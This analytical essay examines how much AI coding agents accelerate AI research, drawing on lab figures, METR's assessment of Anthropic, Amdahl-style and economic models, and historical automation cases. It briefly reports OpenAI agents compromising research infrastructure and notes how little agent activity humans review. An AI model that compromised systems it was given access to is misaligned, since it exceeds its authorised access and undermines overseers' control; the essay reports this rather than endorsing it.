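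In 2023 researchers wrote nearly all their code themselves, sometimes copying a snippet from a chatbot. Coding agents, which spread in 2025, can edit files, run programs and correct their own errors. Suppose an experiment takes ten days: four to write the code, four to run it, and two to choose the question and judge the result. If an agent writes the code instantly, the experiment still takes six days, a 1.67-fold speedup.

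### The laboratories' own figures

Most figures on automation come from companies that sell coding agents, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only code accepted into the company's shared programs, so it leaves out experimental scripts. It also misses some of Claude's lines because the records have gaps. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more with scripts included, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of that claim.

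Claude's share of the code does not measure how much time it saved. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the code was for work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

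If an engineer used to spend half her time writing code and can now write it eight times as fast, she can do the same mix of work 1.8 times as fast. But Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calculated that eight times as much code implies more than twice the research output per person, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree with him.

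Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates work, including work other than coding, on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working without people). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records.

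If that 26% were a share of total working time and Claude did it instantly, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast. Tasks at AL3 could add to the gain, but the index measures who does the work, not how much time this saves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A workday is eight hours, so one agent running around the clock counts as three agent-workdays per day.

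Over about six months, OpenAI's agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of their successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### Waiting for people

Human attention already limits what agents can do. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so even an infinitely fast agent would shorten a session by only about a fifth. Employees can get more done by running several sessions at once, but this doesn't shorten any one session and gives them more agents to supervise. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in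 spring 2026.

People can also read very little of what the agents do. Raj reports that in August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform. Monitoring software flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work each week and passed about 50 of these to a human.

Code review has become a bottleneck too, much as verification did in chip design. Anthropic says its staff began producing code faster than people could review it, and an automated reviewer now also reads each proposed change. In a test on past code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on the company's claude.ai.

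*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the strain on reviewers at a business software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It did not examine AI research, where coding may take up a different share of the work.

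The average active developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He et al. estimated how much of this was due to AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracting the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at the level of use reached in April 2026.

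The true effect could be smaller. Two other methods, which compare AI users only with developers who had not yet started using AI, gave average gains of 14% and 18% after adoption, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. But developers chose when to start, and the company did not limit their use of the tools, so even 1.46 may be high for a typical firm.

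The number of pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped by relying on automated review, which grew from 19% to 84% of pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss code that works now but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues also could not measure what the extra code accomplished, so the study can't show whether customers got better software.

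*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code closer to AI research, in public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. For "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once, the share of changes reviewed by people fell below 30%. But people reviewed only about half of this group's changes in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

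### Computing power

Experiments need computing power to run, however quickly an agent writes the code. The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. It rose along with the use of coding agents, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, and either could explain the increase. OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

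Events that month suggest chips were already scarce. OpenAI restricted research on Astra, its most capable model, because early evidence suggested it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allotted to one kind of training and experimentation on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers used more computing power for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. If there had been plenty of spare chips, much of that other work could already have been running.

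When chips are scarce, agents that propose and code more experiments help only if someone can pick the ones worth running. Anthropic says its employees, working with AI, have produced far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

Agents have also caused delays. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release.

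### Choosing experiments and judging results

Agents do best when somebody else has set a goal that software can check. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3-fold on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

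This result is strong evidence that Claude got better at the task, but it does not mean that Anthropic can train models 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and code that engineers have spent years improving presumably has less room for improvement. The test also leaves out choosing the goal and waiting for a large training run.

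Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone off course, gave Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. It rated the answer of Anthropic's best model better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' answers better only about 20% of the time. A researcher can't tell beforehand whether her own choice is a good one, so always following Claude's advice could replace many good decisions with worse ones.

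In another experiment, agents proposed and tested their own ideas on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched what the weak supervisor could do alone, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, much as promising results in early drug screening do not guarantee success at full scale.

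### How much faster the models improve

A measure of the whole process should show how quickly better models arrive. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But in the private version, Anthropic called a speedup of more than two times plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), which adds that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

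METR staff then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They published their findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard tests into one number. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth before then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

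| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase in the growth rate, AI on its own would have raised the rate about 1.7-fold, or 1.3-fold by the estimate that includes other developers' models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved without its agents.

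According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR also cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. METR added that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

Readers can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster too.

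Scores on capability measures also began rising faster before agents wrote much code. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found a clear acceleration that seemed to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Such models could make scores rise faster even if researchers worked no faster than before.

Another common measure is how long a software task can take a person before a model fails at it half the time. Anthropic gives lengths of about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. These figures imply a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second, though three models are too few to show that progress slowed. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code for nearly all of the first year, so automated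 coding can't be the main cause of that year's rapid growth.

The choice of tests also affects how fast progress appears. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, a company that concentrates on coding agents would appear to progress faster on Anthropic's index than on Epoch's.

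Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. According to The Indian Express, those using its most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right and the whole process ran twice as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that their work had originally taken about 55% of the total time. The rest would have gone to steps AI had not sped up, such as long training runs.

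The employees may also be overestimating the gain. In March, 130 of them gave a median estimate of 4-fold, but Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because earlier METR research had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The comparison also slightly understates the newest model's effect, since the index covers a whole year in which most work was done with weaker models.

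METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how well supported METR's finding is. Even if the finding is right, human review or scarce chips could be holding the speedup to 2-fold instead of 12-fold, because a bottleneck can slow research without stopping it.

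## Whether the older cases predict what happens in AI research

Anthropic redacted the analysis of what limits its research, so outsiders have to judge partly from fields that have already automated a stage of their research. The table compares those fields with AI research. The gains are measured in different units, so a larger number does not always mean a larger gain.

| Stage automated | Gain at that stage | What became the limit | Could money widen it? | Did early results predict final ones? |
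|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 23-fold more logic gates per designer, 1990–2001 | Checking the design, then manufacture | Checking, yes, by hiring; manufacture, only slightly | Partly; before 2020 about a third of chips needed no further manufacturing run |
| Compound synthesis | Perhaps 800-fold more compounds per chemist | Finding compounds worth developing, then trials | Partly | Poorly |
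| Drug screening | 10-fold lower cost per library | Improving the hits, then trials | Partly | Poorly; about nine in ten candidates failed in people |
| Protein structures | Roughly 2.5- to 4.5-fold lower cost by 2008 | Making and crystallising proteins, then learning what they do | Partly | A correct structure seldom showed whether a drug would help |
| Genome sequencing | At least 170,000-fold lower cost | Interpreting variants, then developing treatments | Partly; specialists, but not more families with a rare variant | Sometimes; genetic support went with 2.6-fold better odds |
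| AI drug design | 2- to 4-fold less time to a candidate, by one company's account | Trials | Partly; more centres, but not faster disease | For safety, apparently; for efficacy, not yet |
| AI research | 8-fold more code merged per engineer at Anthropic | Unsettled; perhaps computing power, human review or the choice of experiments | Computing power, yes, with a delay | Unclear; some small-scale results fail at full scale |

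The fourth column matters a great deal for a forecast. If a company can pay to expand the capacity of the next stage, it can use the money it saves through automation to speed up the rest of the work as well.

### Perfect machines and a fixed budget

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how much difference this makes. He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and asks how fast a laboratory can make progress on a fixed budget. In his model

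rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where r is the output of one task and θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. At θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, so one very productive task can make up for slow ones. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low values dominate. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and a machine raises one of them to a million. The ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean rises only to just under 2.

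Amdahl's law also combines the speeds of a system's parts as a harmonic mean. But when machines account for a third of spending and become infinitely productive, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.5 times, while Jones gets 2.25 times.

The difference comes from reallocating the budget. Suppose a laboratory spends $30 million a year on machines and $60 million on people, and each result takes nine months. If it has divided its budget as well as possible and θ is −1, machine tasks take three of the nine months, matching their one-third share of the budget. Perfect machines cut the nine months to six, the 1.5-fold speedup that Amdahl's law gives. But the laboratory no longer needs the $30 million for machines and moves it to the human tasks, which now get 1.5 times as much money and take four months instead of six. Cutting the total from nine months to four is a 2.25-fold speedup.

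Jones took the one-third share from official statistics, in which labour makes up about two-thirds of research spending. Much of the rest pays for buildings, materials and equipment such as telescopes, which AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, perfecting AI saves 1.5 of the nine months and $15 million. Spending that $15 million on the remaining $75 million of work makes the work 1.2 times as fast, so a result takes 6.25 months, a speedup of 1.44.

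The second step in each calculation works only if spending more money on the remaining stage makes it faster. A company testing rentosertib can't shorten a 52-week treatment to 35 weeks by spending what it saved on chemistry. When the remaining stage has a fixed length, the overall speedup stays at the factor of 1.5 given by Amdahl's law.

So far the machines have only become better at tasks they already did, but Jones finds that how many human tasks they take over matters much more. The table covers the case where AI is infinitely good at every machine task and also takes over some share of the human ones. The middle column shows the result of applying Amdahl's law to the same case.

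| Human tasks taken over | Speedup with the budget left where it was | Speedup in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 |
| 90% | 15 | 225 |

Jones therefore thinks extremely capable AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. The gain may be modest in fields where experiments make up much of the work, such as drug development. AI research is hard to classify because its experiments run on computers but still take time and money.

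### How strong the bottlenecks are

These results are very sensitive to θ. Perfecting the machines in the first example would speed up progress 2.25-fold at θ = −1, 3.4-fold at θ = −0.5, and without limit at θ = 0.

Jones's main evidence is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ was negative in all of them, and about −1 in the median field. But as Jones acknowledges in a footnote, the study estimated θ from differences between researchers, not between their machines. It therefore doesn't show whether a slow computer holds back a project more or less than a weak colleague does.

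Jones also argues from history. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast. He also cites AlphaFold as a huge advance that does little by itself to speed up drug design. Bronwyn Hall, who commented on his paper, makes a similar point about particle physics, where computers transformed key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can also create new work for people.

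This is the same kind of evidence as the table of cases, so the two don't separately support strong bottlenecks. Slow progress after a great improvement in one tool is compatible with a low θ, but doesn't establish it. Progress may instead have stayed slow because the remaining questions in economics are harder, which Jones's model represents with a different parameter.

### Training runs in place of clinical trials

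In AI research, a large training run is much like a late clinical trial. It is slow and expensive, and it produces the decisive result. Developers use smaller, cheaper tests to choose what goes into it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, name months-long training and costly experiments as two possible bottlenecks, though they think developers could find ways around both.

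*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that every copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, giving 900 times as much mental work. The researchers guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI would progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already waiting for computing power.

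The same interviews suggest that early tests in AI can mislead, as they do in drug research, because some methods work only on large models. Training on human ratings, for instance, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-2, so a laboratory that rejected every idea that failed on a small model might have missed it.

Two researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that AI could easily generate ideas and that the hard part would be discarding the bad ones. Another expected most ideas to be mediocre and a few to matter a great deal. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues fear that automation will only move the backlog to laboratory experiments across much of science. But they expect fields that can check results by computer to advance faster than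 others, which would favour AI research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers the possibility that agents become much better at optimising AI benchmarks without improving as much at ordinary work. Anyone who judged progress by those benchmarks would then see a great acceleration that most users of AI would not.

### Reasons to expect a different outcome

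An AI laboratory can repeat a software experiment more easily than a drug company can repeat a trial. It needs no volunteers or regulator's permission, and it can train the same model twice with one change between the runs. It can also take some ideas that scored badly in small tests and try them on larger models, to see how far the small tests can be trusted. Drug companies can rarely try compounds that did badly in early tests on patients.

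Computing power is also easier to increase than the number of patients in trials. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, while Tomašev and colleagues point out that the supply of trial volunteers is inherently limited. But the chips still need factories, buildings and power. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

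Laboratories may also need less computing power per experiment. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the real limit is the number of experiments, and that doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the number a laboratory can run on the same chips. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Forethought replies that the number of these the world could run fell over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the stock of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This reply is good but not decisive, because laboratories were also hiring quickly, and the extra researchers may have made up for the lost experiments.

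Attempts to measure the trade-off have not produced a clear answer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute researchers' work for computing power. In their baseline model the two were strong substitutes, so plentiful AI researchers could make up for scarce chips. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, they found almost no substitution. Whitfill and Wu later helped write the Cunningham paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

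Better algorithms may also need more chips before they pay off. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. They illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until T rises too. If AI research works this way, automated researchers could invent excellent algorithms and still have to wait for a larger data centre.

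Perhaps the best reason to doubt that the older cases apply to AI research is that AI may take over many stages at once. Synthesis robots never progressed to running clinical trials, but AI models at Anthropic went in about three years from supplying short snippets of code to proposing and running some experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of complementary tasks and lets the share that only people can do shrink as AI improves. It deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power, so it can't show whether chips would be the remaining limit. Taking over many stages also speeds up research less than one might expect until few human tasks remain. In Jones's table, taking over 90% of the human tasks instead of half raises the speedup from 9-fold to 225-fold.

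### The dispute over a speed limit

Forethought's note on computing power is mainly a reply to economists who expect a low ceiling on AI progress. Its subject is a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without any additional hardware. The economists' formula has the same form as Jones's, with two inputs, mental work and computing power. If the two have equal weight and computing power stays fixed, then even unlimited mental work can raise the speed of progress to at most

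maximum speedup = 0.5^(1/θ)

Estimates of θ (ρ in Forethought's notation) for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Jones's preferred value of −1 gives a maximum speedup of 2 times, a common estimate for American manufacturing (about −0.4) gives 6 times, and −0.15 gives about 100 times.

Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI, because they come from periods when the ratio of workers to equipment changed about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful, which fast AI researchers might do in weeks. There are also several routes to better AI, and it is enough for one of them to avoid the bottleneck.

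The note then estimates θ from the maximum speedup. A maximum below 10 seems implausible to its author, so θ is probably above −0.3, and most likely between −0.2 and 0. The answer therefore depends largely on one person's sense, informed by talks with researchers, of what unlimited mental work could achieve. The five interviews don't narrow it much, because the researchers' guesses correspond to nearly the whole range of θ in dispute. By the same formula, 900 times as much mental work would make progress 2 times as fast at θ = −1, about 10 times at −0.2 and 20 times at −0.07.

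Forethought's note gives a 10–40% chance that AI will raise effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. A later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), estimates that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

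### Limits to working in parallel

Unlimited researchers might not help even with plenty of chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two copies of the same factory make twice as many goods, but two teams that invent the same algorithm have made only one invention. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work among them and combine the results. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues that standard models leave out this limit.

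Part of the limit is that steps in a training run have to wait for earlier steps, just as each layer of a chip has to go on top of the last. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but finishing one experiment sooner takes faster chips or another technical advance. The other part is coordination, since a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try next.

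Trammell distinguishes three outcomes after full automation, depending on how fast parallelisation technology, the means of doing research in parallel, improves. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the limit on parallel research never matters. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology under study, progress still accelerates without end, though later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

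Copies of an AI model have some advantages over people in collaborating, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs instantly. Trammell therefore expects a large jump in how many researchers can work together. But because the copies are so similar, they also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem to find the size at which extra agents stop helping. Nobody seems to have measured this well, so he has identified a possible bottleneck but hasn't shown that it is near.

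### Whether the gains sustain themselves

AI models help to build their successors, which drug robots never did. Chan et al. (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which better systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better systems. They list diminishing returns as one of the things that could slow this loop, since computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate.

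Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could keep AI progress accelerating even if companies added no people or chips. Their condition multiplies three effects:

(algorithmic gain from more research) × (extra research from a more capable model) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The paper sets the first at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both seem to have tripled each year. It sets the third at 6.5, measuring capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

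Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If the entire 4-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff estimated occurred over that 16-point increase, each point raised productivity by about 9%, compounded. That is below the threshold, even though the estimate is probably too high and covers only some research work.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. At 9% per point, the product of the three effects is about 0.6. If a company adds 1% more research effort from outside, algorithms improve by 1%, which leads to a further 0.6% improvement, then 0.36%, and eventually a total of about 2.5%. The roughly twofold speedup that METR estimated at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself.

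The conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. First, the calculation uses an average, which would not show a recent change. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight 15%, the total gain would still have been almost 4-fold, but the loop would have reached the threshold by now. Second, published estimates of algorithmic progress differ. Cunningham and colleagues used a tripling each year, which covers only the first phase of training, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all phases together. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% average would be enough. In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

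Even a loop above the threshold may stop. If AI can reduce only one part of a model's training cost, the other parts limit the total savings, as Amdahl's law describes. Some parts also can't be reduced below a minimum. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding.

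### How the cases were chosen

The older cases were chosen because automating one stage did not speed up discovery as a whole, so they can't show how often that happens. If 50 fields had each automated one stage, someone looking for such cases could have found six whether discovery had sped up in 10 of the fields or in 40. To estimate the odds for AI research, a historian would have to start with a list of automated stages chosen without regard to whether discovery sped up afterward.

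The verdicts also depend on which final result one counts and when one judges it. Genome sequencing looks disappointing if one counts treatments but not if one counts diagnoses, and Tomašev and colleagues present the fall in its cost as a major success. The Protein Structure Initiative looked worse when it closed than it did after AlphaFold. Coding agents have been in wide use for less than two years, so a verdict on AI research could also change.

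Chip design is the only case for which anyone has published a full estimate of what the work would have cost without the new tools, and critics dispute the roadmap that estimate comes from. In drug development, nobody knows how far productivity would have fallen if chemists had kept making compounds one at a time.

Five of the six older cases also feed largely into one industry, drug development. Faster synthesis, screening, structure determination, sequencing and molecular design were all held back by the same human trials, regulators and poorly understood diseases, so the five cases are closer to one observation than to five. Chan et al. also find diminishing returns in hardware and agriculture, but a field can have diminishing returns without having automated anything.

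That leaves chip design as the only older case from outside medicine, and in several ways it is the closest to AI research. Engineers do most of their testing on computers, then commit to a slow, expensive physical step. Automation did not make chip projects much shorter or cheaper, but each project produced a far more capable chip. If AI research followed the same course, laboratories might release new models about as often as before and spend more on each one, while each release brought a larger improvement than the last.
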